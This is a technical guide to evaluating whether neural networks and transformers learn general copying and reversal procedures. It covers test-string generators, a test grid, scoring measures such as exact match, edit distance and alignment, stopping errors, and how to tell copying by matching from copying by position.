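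Some networks, including Zaremba and Sutskever's, learn long strings only after short ones. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) therefore moved to the next length once the network got, for example, 90 percent of outputs entirely right. About one batch in five used a length chosen at random from the whole range, so the network trained on a mixture of lengths throughout.

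Test lengths should start just above the training maximum. A network that fails there has overfitted the training lengths, while one that fails only at ten times the maximum may have a nearly correct procedure that accumulates errors. If the shortest test string is twice the training maximum, both networks may score zero. Lengths should also be drawn from a band rather than fixed at a single value, in case the network does unusually well or badly at one length. Wen and colleagues used bands that double, from 128–255 up to 2,048–4,095, with 50 strings in each.

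The longest test strings should fit within any known limit on the network's memory, because the network will fail on longer ones regardless of what it learned.

### New symbols and familiar symbols in new places

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, devised a copying test that changes the content of the strings but not their length. The learner sees five-digit binary numbers, each paired with itself, such as 00010 with 00010 and 01100 with 01100. These numbers are all even, so they end in 0. The learner then has to decide what goes with 11111.

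Marcus reports, based only on informal testing, that adults consistently answer 11111. The examples fit the rule "copy the number", but they fit the rule "copy an even number and subtract 1 from an odd one" equally well, and that rule gives 11110. The test therefore measures which of several rules consistent with the examples a learner prefers.

To describe what is new about 11111, Marcus treats each input as a list of features, here its five digits. The training space consists of every input whose feature values all occurred in training. The number 00000 is not among his examples but lies inside the training space, because the examples include a 0 in every position. The number 11111 lies outside it, because no example ends in 1. Marcus argues that feedforward networks and simple recurrent networks, both then popular in psychology, cannot extend a rule such as copying beyond this space.

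The reason lies in how these networks learn. Each digit has its own input unit, and after each example the training algorithm changes the weight from input unit i to unit j by

Δw_ij = −η δ_j x_i

where x_i is the value of the input, δ_j measures the error at unit j, and η sets the size of the step. If the last digit is 0 in every example, its x_i is always 0 and the weights leading from it never change. What the network learns about copying a 1 in the other four places has no effect on those weights.

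In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) ran the test on a network with five inputs connected directly to five outputs. They trained it on the 16 even numbers and tested it on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 training runs, it got all the even numbers right and an average of 12 percent of the odd ones. The score on odd numbers was probably above zero because the untrained weights kept their random starting values, which sometimes gave the right output by chance.

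Mitchell and Bowers then made one change, switching to a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. Anything it learns about a 1 in the second place therefore also applies to a 1 in the fifth. This network copied all the odd numbers correctly. It can compute fewer functions than the first network, so its success was not due to extra power. The shared weights rule out solutions that treat the last digit differently from the others, including the one that always writes 0 there.

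The result refutes the belief, held by both supporters and critics of neural networks, that a network can generalize only to inputs that share features with its training examples. Marcus's narrower claim still holds, since the standard network failed as he predicted. The researchers built the convolutional network to treat the five positions alike, so it did not have to learn this. Mitchell and Bowers reply that people also depend on seeing how the positions correspond, and would find the unseen symbol much harder too if each position had its own arbitrary pair of symbols and the output scrambled the order.

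#### How unfamiliar a new symbol should be

*Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman's 1998 reply to Marcus, argues that failure on an entirely new feature is normal and happens in animals too. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop the neurons that respond to them. People who take a copying test have years of experience with the digits, while the network has only its training examples, so it is unfair to compare the two on a feature that is new only to the network.

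Elman considers the use of a familiar item in a new role a more important kind of novelty. He trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. The word "boy" occurred as a subject but never as a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, the network still assigned "boy" a low probability as an object, but after 10,000 it treated "boy" as a possible object, like the other words for people. "Boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as those words, and the network's internal representation of it had become similar to theirs.

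A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so it handles a familiar symbol in a new position better than Marcus's networks did. But a symbol that never occurred in training still has its random initial input vector, and training has only made the network less likely to output it. If a network trained on the letters a to h fails to copy a z, the cause may be that it was never trained on z, not that its copying rule is wrong. A more informative test uses a symbol that appeared in training but that the network never had to copy.

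#### Copying in speech

Experiments on reduplication, in which a language repeats all or part of a word, include a good example of such a test. Suppose a learner hears that *pala* becomes *papala* and *tala* becomes *tatala*. Given the new word *kala*, a learner with the copying rule produces *kakala*. One who has learned only that *pa* and *ta* can go in front of a word produces *pakala* or *takala*.

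In *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Beguš (2020) trained networks to generate sound from random numbers so that a second network could not distinguish the results from real recordings. The training set had 996 recordings of invented words and their reduplicated forms. It included 27 words beginning with *s*, such as *sala*, but none of their reduplicated forms, so the networks had no examples of *s* being copied. No other sound in the recordings closely resembled *s*.

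Beguš identified which of a network's 100 input numbers controlled reduplication and which controlled the presence of an *s*, then set both to extreme values. The network produced reduplicated words beginning with *s* that were very similar to human recordings kept out of training. This is evidence that it could apply the pattern to a sound it had never reduplicated. However, this differs from the usual copy test because the network received no word to copy, and the researcher had to set its inputs to get the right kind of output. The experiment therefore does not measure how reliably a network copies a new sound on request.

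Beguš cites several studies from 2018 to 2020 reporting that networks can learn reduplication from written symbols. Older networks had more difficulty, even with recognizing it. In *Acquiring Receptive Morphology*, from the 1990s, Gasser trained recurrent networks to detect whether two syllables began with the same consonant or ended with the same rhyme. The networks failed to learn this when they received the sounds one at a time. When given a ready-made representation of each whole syllable, they generalized to new pairs, though imperfectly. The test pairs used the same sounds as the training pairs, so the experiment tested generalization to new combinations of sounds but not to new sounds.

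### Regular patterns that random strings rarely contain

Random test strings are easy to generate but very similar to one another in structure. A random binary string of 40 symbols has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of containing 20 identical symbols in a row. A network could fail on every string with such a run and still get a perfect score on a thousand random strings.

Kaiser and Sutskever designed the Neural GPU to learn algorithms. The network writes the entire input into a grid of numbers, then repeatedly updates the whole grid using the same convolutional weights at every position. Each update moves information only a short distance, but the number of updates equals the length of the input, so information can travel from one end to the other. With about 30,000 weights, the network learned to copy, reverse and duplicate strings, and to add and multiply binary numbers.

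After training on sequences of up to 41 symbols, Kaiser and Sutskever found no errors in copying or reversal at any length they tested, up to 4,001. For duplication, the training inputs had up to 20 bits and the test inputs up to 2,000. These are among the strongest results on generalizing to longer inputs for any network trained from examples, but the grid fixes the length of the output, so the network does not have to decide when to stop. Kaiser and Sutskever also searched through 729 training runs for each result. In the arithmetic tasks, usually only a few of those runs generalized to 2,000-bit numbers, whereas all the models learned copying quickly and generalized perfectly.

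A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reported failures that random tests had missed. One model multiplied random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly and got 2 × 2 right, but it could fail when both 2s had many zeros in front of them. The chance that two random 100-digit strings both begin with 99 zeros is 1 in 10^198, so no practical amount of random testing would have revealed the fault. These failures show that a model can be almost perfect on long random inputs and still fail on simple ones, but they were in arithmetic and are not evidence that the Neural GPU makes mistakes when copying or reversing regular strings.

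Wen and colleagues found a similar weakness in copying. They trained transformers on random binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with both symbols equally likely. The networks copied new strings of this kind perfectly but did badly on others, such as strings made mostly of one symbol. Repeated stretches are a problem for a network that copies by matching, because the same few symbols occur in several places. Networks trained instead on the uneven strings eventually copied every kind almost perfectly, up to the training length. They still failed on longer strings, whichever of four standard treatments of position the researchers used.

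A general procedure has to work on every valid string, including one with 20 identical symbols in a row. Such strings rarely occur at random, so errors on them hardly affect a network's average accuracy on random strings. But regular strings are common in practice, for instance in zero-padded numbers, tables and readings from a sensor that repeats a cycle.

#### Six ways to generate strings

The first four generators below come from Wen and colleagues. The last two add simple patterns that the others rarely produce. Each example has 15 symbols.

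| Generator | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draw each symbol independently, with equal chances | abbabaaabbabbba |
| Imbalanced | Pick a probability p for the whole string, then make each symbol a with probability p and b otherwise | aaabaaaaaaabaaa |
| Repeated block | Repeat a short random block to the required length, then flip each symbol with a small probability | abbaabaaabbaabb |
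| Recursive-flip | Start with one random symbol s, then repeatedly replace s with s c s, where c is a new random symbol each time | abaaabababaaaba |
| Long runs | Alternate between two symbols, drawing the length of each run from one tenth to one half of the string | aaaaaabbbbbaaaa |
| All-identical | Repeat one symbol | aaaaaaaaaaaaaaa |

For imbalanced strings, Wen and colleagues draw p from seven values between 0.05 and 0.95. One of them is 0.5, so about one string in seven is an ordinary uniform string. When p is 0.95, runs of the common symbol average 20 symbols. For repeated blocks, they use blocks of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols and flip each symbol with a probability q between 0.02 and 0.30. A block of m symbols stays unchanged with probability (1 − q)^m, so lowering q gradually increases the repetition without changing the string's length.

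Recursive-flip strings contain very little information, although they look complicated. After K rounds, the string has 2^(K+1) − 1 symbols, but only the first symbol and the K inserted ones were chosen freely. Only 1,024 such strings therefore have 1,023 symbols, and a network that recognized the pattern could store any of them in ten bits. Wen and colleagues obtain other lengths by truncating longer strings. Almost half of a full string is an exact repeat of an earlier stretch, while the longest repeat in a uniform binary string of similar length is usually about 20 symbols.

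A full recursive-flip string also reads the same in both directions, so a network that copied it instead of reversing it would still score perfectly. A reversal test should therefore avoid recursive-flip strings of length 15, 31, 63 and so on, and the experimenter should discard any other palindromes. Strings of one repeated symbol are palindromes at every length, so they cannot test order, but they do test whether the network writes the right number of symbols before it stops.

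### A test grid

The following grid is for a network trained to copy or reverse uniform strings of 1 to 40 letters, with all lengths equally common. The letters a to w can occur anywhere in a string, and x can occur anywhere except at the beginning. The letters y and z never occur in strings that the network has to copy or reverse. To make them familiar, the experimenter mixes in a second task, with its own label, that uses them. This task could be to output only the last letter of a string for a copying network, and only the first for a reversing network.

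Each cell gives the number of test strings, whose lengths are spread evenly across the band. The imbalanced, repeated-block, recursive-flip and long-run strings each use two letters picked at random from a to w.

| Test strings | Lengths 21–40 | Lengths 41–50 | Lengths 51–100 | Lengths 101–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Uniform, beginning with x | 300 | – | – | – |
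| Uniform, with one letter changed to y or z | 300 | – | – | – |
| Imbalanced | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Repeated block | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Recursive-flip | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Long runs | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| All-identical, one string per length | 20 | 10 | 50 | 300 |

This makes 6,980 strings, which a small network can process quickly. The tests with x, y and z stay within the training lengths so that a failure cannot be due to length. A string of 400 letters takes up 802 positions, including the output, the separator and the end marker, so training has to cover that many.

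Each cell uses 300 strings because a network that fails on 1 percent of the strings a generator produces has only about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of getting 300 in a row right. A perfect score in one cell is therefore good evidence that the error rate for that generator and length band is below 1 percent. With 50 strings, the limit would be about 6 percent. These limits apply only to the kind of string tested, which is why the grid has so many rows.

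The experimenter should train several networks from different random starting points and report the result of each. Wen and colleagues trained eight networks for each setting in their small-scale experiments because results varied noticeably between runs, especially near the edge of the training range. One successful run is enough to show that the design can learn the task, but estimating how likely training is to succeed requires the share of runs that did.

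If the networks fail on the regular strings, the experimenter can add some of those strings to the training data, but should keep at least one generator out of training. Wen and colleagues trained on imbalanced strings and kept recursive-flip strings for testing, so a high score on them could not come from practice with the same pattern.

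## Scoring the outputs and classifying the errors

The simplest way to score an output is to compare it with the correct string position by position. Per-symbol accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right symbol, and exact-match accuracy is the share of strings in which every symbol is right. A third measure, edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct string. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) counts these changes in tokens rather than characters, because language models generate tokens.

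These measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose each network copies 100 strings of 100 symbols. One makes a single mistake in every string, so its per-symbol accuracy is 99 percent and its exact-match accuracy is zero. The other copies 90 strings perfectly and writes nonsense for the remaining ten, so it scores about 90 percent on both measures. A general procedure has to get the whole output right, so exact-match accuracy is the most direct evidence of whether a network has learned one. The other two measures are more useful for diagnosing errors.

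### From single symbols to whole strings

If each symbol has the same chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all L symbols are right is p^L. The table gives the resulting exact-match accuracy in percent.

| Per-symbol accuracy | Length 10 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 37 | 0.004 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |

A gradual decline in per-symbol accuracy can therefore look like a sudden drop in exact-match accuracy. Suppose a network gets 99.99 percent of symbols right at length 100, 99.9 percent at length 1,000 and 99.5 percent at length 2,000. Its per-symbol accuracy falls by only about half a percentage point, but its exact-match accuracy falls from 99 percent to 37 percent and then to less than 0.01 percent.

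The choice of measure is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looked smooth when measured by edit distance. A survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions whether edit distance is a suitable measure of arithmetic skill. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact matches. Some jumps also remain under graded measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scores on two multiple-choice exams still began to rise sharply at a certain point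 in training when measured by the probability of the right answer. A sudden drop in accuracy on a copy test may likewise be real or a product of the scoring, so the experimenter should report a graded measure alongside exact-match accuracy.

The formula p^L gives exact-match accuracy only if errors are independent, and real errors often cluster. A per-symbol accuracy of 99.9 percent over 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols means 1,000 wrong symbols. If every string contains one wrong symbol, exact-match accuracy is zero, but if all the wrong symbols are in the same string, it is 99.9 percent. The experimenter therefore has to measure exact-match accuracy directly.

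Under teacher forcing, the network receives the correct earlier symbols instead of its own outputs, so one mistake cannot cause others and per-symbol accuracy is usually higher. Exact-match accuracy is the same with either input if the network always outputs its most probable symbol, because the inputs are identical until the first error.

### Why a drop with length does not prove a shortcut

*Faith and Fate* (2023) found that transformers' errors rose rapidly with the size of multi-step problems, and argued that transformers may be too limited for such problems. Part of the argument is a proof that the probability of failure approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent steps grows. But this is true of anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who knows the rule and copies by hand.

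Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that does not assume a missing procedure. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal, usually with 200 examples at each length. Independent errors did not fit the results well. In their own model, small inaccuracies in attention add up over the input, and the output goes wrong when the total passes a threshold. They treat the total as a vector with q components, each drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the length c. The share of outputs that are entirely right is then

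a = P(χ²_q < q / (r c²))

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables, and r is a noise rate. Both q and r depend on the model and the prompt. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)). The table compares this case with independent errors, giving exact-match accuracy in percent. In both columns, half the strings are right at length L₀.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulated errors, q = 2 |
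|---|---|---|
| L₀/4 | 84 | over 99.9 |
| L₀/2 | 71 | 94 |
| L₀ | 50 | 50 |
| 2L₀ | 25 | 16 |
| 4L₀ | 6 | 4 |

Accumulated errors produce a plateau followed by a steep drop, which is easy to mistake for the point where a shortcut stops working. On list reversal, the formula fit the accuracy of all three language models well, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, since many falling curves look alike, and Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that a different assumption about how errors grow fits about as well. Stronger evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew when they put the complete algorithm in the prompt, so the models' difficulty there was in carrying out the procedure rather than finding it.

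The formula failed completely only on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors varied erratically as the numbers grew longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fitted the formula.

The range of lengths over which exact-match accuracy falls also helps identify the cause. If a network has a constant, independent error rate of 0.1 percent per symbol, its accuracy falls from 90 percent at a length of about 105 to 10 percent at about 2,300, regardless of where its training range ends. If it has learned to stop after 20 symbols, its accuracy falls from 100 percent at length 20 to zero at length 21.

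### Finding the original error by alignment

Position-by-position scoring is misleading when a network skips or repeats a symbol. If the correct output is 8 3 6 1 5 2 7 4 and the network skips only the 6, it produces 8 3 1 5 2 7 4. Every position from the third onward is then scored as wrong, even though the remaining digits are in the correct order.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
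| Correct output | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Network's output, by position | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | end marker |
| Network's output, aligned | 8 | 3 | – | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose a network copying 8 3 6 1 5 2 7 4 omits the 6 and writes 8 3 1 5 2 7 4. Only two of the eight positions match, so per-symbol accuracy is 25 percent, the same as for a network that writes 8 3 and then six wrong symbols. The edit distance is 1, because inserting the 6 corrects the output. Doubling a symbol shifts the later symbols in the other direction. The output 8 3 3 6 1 5 2 7 4 also matches at only the first two positions, and deleting one 3 corrects it. The doubled vector in Graves and colleagues' longest copy was an error of this kind.

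The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, published in 1970 for comparing proteins, finds the best way to line up two strings. It fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the lowest cost of lining up the first i symbols of the correct string with the first j symbols of the output. In the simplest version,

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j−1) + m, D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 }

where m is 0 if the two current symbols match and 1 if they differ. The first option pairs the two symbols, the second treats the correct symbol as skipped, and the third treats the output symbol as extra. The table starts with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and its last cell contains the edit distance. Tracing the choices back from that cell gives a list of the matches, substitutions, skips and additions.

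In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used this algorithm to find where language models' copies of nonsense Latin differed from the original. They grouped neighbouring errors into spans because a single mistake can add or remove many symbols. For example, the string 5 3 6 1 8 3 6 4 2 contains 3 6 twice. If a network copies the first 3 6 and then continues with the symbols after the second, it writes 5 3 6 4 2. That one mistake produces an edit distance of 4.

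Alignment can't always identify the error in a repetitive string. If the correct output is eight a's and the network writes seven, it may have skipped one or stopped early, and both errors produce the same output. Random guesses also score better when the alphabet is small. Two random binary strings of the same length agree at about half their positions, so the edit distance between them is usually no more than about half their length.

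### Stopping as a separate skill

Exact-match accuracy gives the same score to a network that writes nonsense and one that writes the right symbols but stops too soon, as Zavoral and colleagues' copying networks mostly did.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) investigated whether training a network to predict where its output ends also affects the rest of that output. They trained LSTMs and transformers with and without an end marker after each training output. Their most relevant task was SCAN, as they did not test copying or reversal. In SCAN, the network turns artificial commands into actions, so "walk left twice" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk.

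The researchers trained networks on outputs up to a chosen length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. They scored the networks trained with an end marker in two ways. In the normal test, the output ended when the network produced the marker. In the forced-length test, the researchers set the marker's probability to zero and cut the output at the correct length. They could use only the forced-length test for networks trained without a marker. The table gives the median exact-match accuracy, in percent, over five training runs.

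| Network | Longest training output | Trained with marker, normal test | Trained with marker, forced length | Trained without marker, forced length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| LSTM | 26 | 61 | 71 | 83 |
| LSTM | 40 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Transformer | 22 | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| Transformer | 26 | 0 | 76 | 82 |
| Transformer | 40 | 0 | 97 | 100 |

The transformer trained on outputs of up to 40 actions scored zero when it had to stop by itself and 97 percent when it did not, so nearly all its failures were failures to stop correctly. For the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions, forcing the correct length hardly helped, but training without the end marker raised the score to 61 percent, which means that learning to predict the marker had also made the actions themselves less accurate. The scores at 22 are also low partly because about 80 percent of the test commands followed a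 pattern, such as "walk around left thrice", that was missing from training.

Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTM's internal states to find out why the end-of-sequence marker hurt performance. Once the marker became the most probable output, the states stayed in one small region. When the researchers made the network continue anyway, it tended to repeat its last action or add unrelated ones, such as jumping in response to a command that mentioned only walking. Training without the marker also helped LSTMs close brackets correctly in strings ten times longer than those they were trained on. It did not consistently improve German-to-English translation, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

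Forcing the output to the correct length shows whether a network can produce the right content beyond the point where it would have stopped. But it also gives the network the length, which a general procedure has to work out from the input. If the input is one repeated letter, almost nothing is left to test, since a network that writes that letter forever scores 100 percent. A poor continuation is also hard to interpret, because training never required the network to write anything after the end marker. The experimenter should therefore report both the normal and forced-length scores, along with the share of outputs that are correct up to the point where the network stopped.

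Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Copying Under Repetition* that some transformers cannot stop correctly on long repetitive strings, however they are trained. The proof covers a class of transformers whose only information about position is an adjustment to the attention scores that becomes constant beyond some distance. If the computer adds up the attention terms one at a time and rounds each sum, then after enough repeats of one letter, another repeat changes nothing. The network then makes the same next prediction whether or not the copy is complete, so it either makes a mistake before the end or keeps writing the letter past the end.

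The scoring program can also conceal stopping errors. Language models may add other text to their answers, so the program has to select which part of a reply to score. Guo and colleagues' program scores the line of only lowercase letters that is closest to the correct length, so if a model writes two attempts, the one with the larger length error is ignored. The program counts an empty reply as a failure. Qwen3.5 gave 112 empty replies to 500 repetitive strings and none to 250 random ones, so discarding the empty replies as technical faults would have made the model look much better at copying repetitive strings.

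### Near misses

A wrong symbol may be a wild guess or a narrow second choice, and none of the measures above distinguishes the two. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how close each decision was. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score. The margin is the score of the next token in the source text minus the highest score among its rivals:

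Δ = s(source token) − max s(any other token)

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token continues the copy when the margin is positive and departs from it when the margin is negative.

Zhang and colleagues tested three language models with 4 to 8 billion weights on passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, and on random strings that resembled security keys. The models copied between 43 and 67 percent of the random strings exactly. In the model whose margins they plotted, correctly copied tokens usually had large margins, while the margins for errors clustered near zero. In one random string, a model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" because the margin was just below zero at that token. In a passage from an article, a model stopped after the first sentence because the margin was negative at the first word of the next.

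The researchers then trained a small add-on to adjust the margins without changing the models' own weights. Average exact-match accuracy rose from 52 to 70 percent. When they removed the adjustment but kept the rest of the add-on, each model scored within half a percentage point of its original result. In many failures, then, the right token had scored just below the one the model chose. But the add-on was trained on copying, so the improvement does not show that the original models already encoded where every passage ended.

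### How many strings and how many networks

A network that gets all n test strings right may still have an error rate of up to roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. With the 300 strings in each cell of the test grid, a perfect score puts that limit at 1 percent. Guo and colleagues used 50 strings for each length and type in their tests of language models, so a perfect score there puts it at about 6 percent. Imperfect scores are also uncertain, since a network that copies 45 of 50 strings correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent.

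Using longer strings does not make up for testing too few of them. Fifty strings of 1,000 symbols contain 50,000 symbols, but these are not 50,000 independent trials, because a network that loses its place once can get hundreds of symbols wrong.

Testing a network on more strings gives a better estimate of its accuracy, but doesn't show how well another training run would do. Guo and colleagues trained three copies of a small transformer that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. All three copied perfectly at every length tested up to 2,000, the longest in training. On strings of 5,008 identical letters, they scored 73, 91 and 3 percent. Networks of another design, which used a common positional encoding called RoPE, averaged 25.7 percent on identical letters near the training limit, with a standard deviation of 36.7 points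 across three seeds. To produce those figures, one network must have scored about 68 percent and the other two less than 10 percent, so none scored close to the average.

### Types of error

The table shows seven errors that a network could make when copying 5 3 6 1 8 3 6 4 2. The interpretation of each error is a hypothesis to test, because different faults can produce the same output. Reversal tests of language models should check whether the model copied the input in its original order instead of reversing it, since Veitsman and colleagues found that pretrained models copied more accurately than they reversed.

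| Error | Example output | What it suggests | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong symbol | 5 3 6 1 9 3 6 4 2 | The network kept its place but retrieved the wrong content | Check whether errors cluster on particular symbols, and measure the margin |
| Skip | 5 3 6 8 3 6 4 2 | The network moved ahead one place too far | Use strings of the same length without repeated symbols; if skips continue, repetition is not the cause |
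| Repeat | 5 3 6 1 1 8 3 6 4 2 | The network failed to move on after writing a symbol | Change the symbols but not the length; an error at the same place points to position, not content |
| Jump to a similar passage | 5 3 6 4 2 | The network finds its place by matching recent symbols | Change one symbol so that 3 6 occurs only once; the jump should disappear |
| Early stop | 5 3 6 1 8 3 | The network has learned a usual output length, or mistakes something in the string for its end | Force the correct length and see whether the rest is right; vary the length and see whether the stopping point moves |
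| Overrun | 5 3 6 1 8 3 6 4 2 4 2 | The network does not detect that it has reached the end of the input | End the string with a symbol that occurs nowhere else; if the overrun stops, repetition had hidden the end |
| Wrong direction | 2 4 6 3 8 1 6 3 5 | The network retrieves the symbol before the current one instead of the symbol after it, or has misidentified the task | Score the output against both orders; state the task differently or add worked examples |

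## Telling copying by matching from copying by position

A transformer can copy a string in two ways. When it copies by matching, it finds where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the input and outputs the input symbol that comes next. When it copies by position, it tracks how many symbols it has written and outputs the input symbol at the corresponding position. Wen and colleagues call these the context-based and the position-based algorithm. Matching fails on strings that repeat themselves, so only copying by position can be a general procedure. However, the two methods give identical outputs on most random strings over a large alphabet.

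They also agree on 8 3 6 1. In the table below, a start marker precedes the string and a separator follows it, and the matching network uses only the last symbol it wrote.

| Output so far | By matching | By position | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 follows the start marker | place 1 holds 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 follows 8 | place 2 holds 3 | 3 |
| 8 3 | 6 follows 3 | place 3 holds 6 | 6 |
| 8 3 6 | 1 follows 6 | place 4 holds 1 | 1 |
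| 8 3 6 1 | the separator follows 1 | place 5 holds the separator | end marker |

Each method has a version for reversal. A matching network outputs the symbol before the match, so after 1 it writes 6, and after 6 it writes 3. A network that works by position counts down from the last place.

Transformers can do the matching with two attention heads in successive layers. An attention head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. In Veitsman and colleagues' description, a previous-token head first stores at each place the symbol just before it, so when 3 follows 8 in the input, the place of the 3 also holds an 8. An induction head in a later layer then finds a place whose stored symbol matches the one the network has just written, so after the network writes 8, the head finds the place of the 3 and outputs 3. Reversal needs an anti-induction head, which finds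 the current symbol itself in the input and outputs the symbol stored there. After the network writes 3, this head finds the 3 and outputs the stored 8.

### Where matching becomes ambiguous

The string abababb causes trouble for a network that matches the last two symbols. Suppose it has already written the first two correctly.

| Output so far | Last two symbols | What follows them in the input | Correct next output |
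|---|---|---|---|
| ab | ab | a, a or b | a |
| aba | ba | b or b | b |
| abab | ab | a, a or b | a |
| ababa | ba | b or b | b |
| ababab | ab | a, a or b | b |
| abababb | bb | the separator | end marker |

The network has just written ab at three of these steps, and the correct next letters are a, a and b, in that order. If it uses only those two letters to predict the next one, it must give the same answer each time. A network that outputs a, the more common continuation, repeats ab without stopping. One that outputs b writes abb and stops. In the scoring table, the first error is an overrun and the second is a jump to a similar passage.

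A longer window helps only if it is longer than every repeated stretch. Here the longest repeated stretch is abab, so matching three or four symbols still leaves an ambiguous step, while matching five does not. More generally, if a network chooses each symbol based only on the last n symbols of its output, it will do the same thing each time those n symbols come up. If the same n symbols come up twice, the network will therefore keep returning to them and never stop. Such a network can copy a string and stop correctly only if no n-gram (a run of n consecutive symbols) occurs in the string twice.

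No fixed window is long enough for every string. An alphabet of D symbols has D^n different n-grams, and a string of L symbols contains L − n + 1 of them. With two symbols and n = 5, there are 32 different 5-grams, so a string of 37 symbols, which contains 33, must repeat one. With 26 letters and the same n, a string can have almost 12 million letters before a repeat is unavoidable, so a test on random letters can miss a weakness that a test on binary strings reveals.

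### Why position is difficult

Copying by position has no trouble with abababb, but the network has to work out where the right place is. In copying, unlike reversal, the distance back to the source symbol depends on the string's length, n. The table counts from the last symbol the network has read, where it computes the next output, so each distance is one smaller than from the output symbol's own place:

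| Task | String length | Places back at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Copy | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Reverse | 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Reverse | 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |

To copy a string, the network has to determine its length, n, and look back that far at every step. To reverse it, the network can ignore n but has to track how many symbols it has already written, since that determines how far to look back. In both tasks, the distance can grow without limit as the strings get longer.

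Labelling every symbol with its distance from the latest marker avoids this problem. In 8 3 6 1, the input symbols get labels 1 to 4, and the separator gets 5, counted from the start marker. The count then restarts at 1 for the output symbols. After writing k symbols, the network looks for the input symbol labelled k + 1. This is still a kind of matching, but labels never repeat within the input, so it works equally well on aaaa. The labels create a new difficulty, because a network that has only seen strings of up to 20 symbols has never had to use label 25.

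The two methods therefore predict different failures, at least for networks that use one of them exclusively:

| Test string | Matching n symbols | Copying by position |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than in training, no repeated n-gram | Correct | Likely to fail, because the distances or labels are new |
| Familiar length, one n-gram duplicated | Jumps or loops | Correct |
| Familiar length, one letter throughout | Right letter, but no reliable way to stop | Correct |

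Wen and colleagues conjecture that large language models copy by a mixture of matching and position, because their copying gets worse both as strings get longer and as strings become more repetitive.

### A transformer built to match

To prove that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings, Jelassi and colleagues specified weights that do it. They used a positional encoding they call Hard-ALiBi, which limits some heads to the current symbol and a fixed number of symbols just before it. The other heads can attend to everything but receive no information about position.

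In the first layer, the head with a window of m symbols outputs h_m, the average of the vectors for the last m symbols. Two such averages are enough to recover a single earlier symbol. At place i,

(t + 1) h_{t+1} − t h_t = x_{i−t}

where x_{i−t} is the vector for the symbol t places back. With t = 1, for example, doubling the average of the last two vectors and subtracting the current one leaves the previous one. The layer can in this way store at every place a key made of the n symbols before it.

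The second layer compares the last n symbols of the output with every key. A complete match scores n, and any other key scores lower by at least a fixed amount. If the weights scale the scores up enough, nearly all the attention goes to the matching place, and the network outputs the symbol there. This cannot work for the first n outputs, because there are not yet n symbols to match. For those, the construction uses distances from the start marker and the separator, so even this network copies the beginning of the string by position.

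The construction can fail only when the input contains the same n-gram twice. For random strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D, Jelassi and colleagues show that

error rate < probability of a repeated n-gram < L² / D^n.

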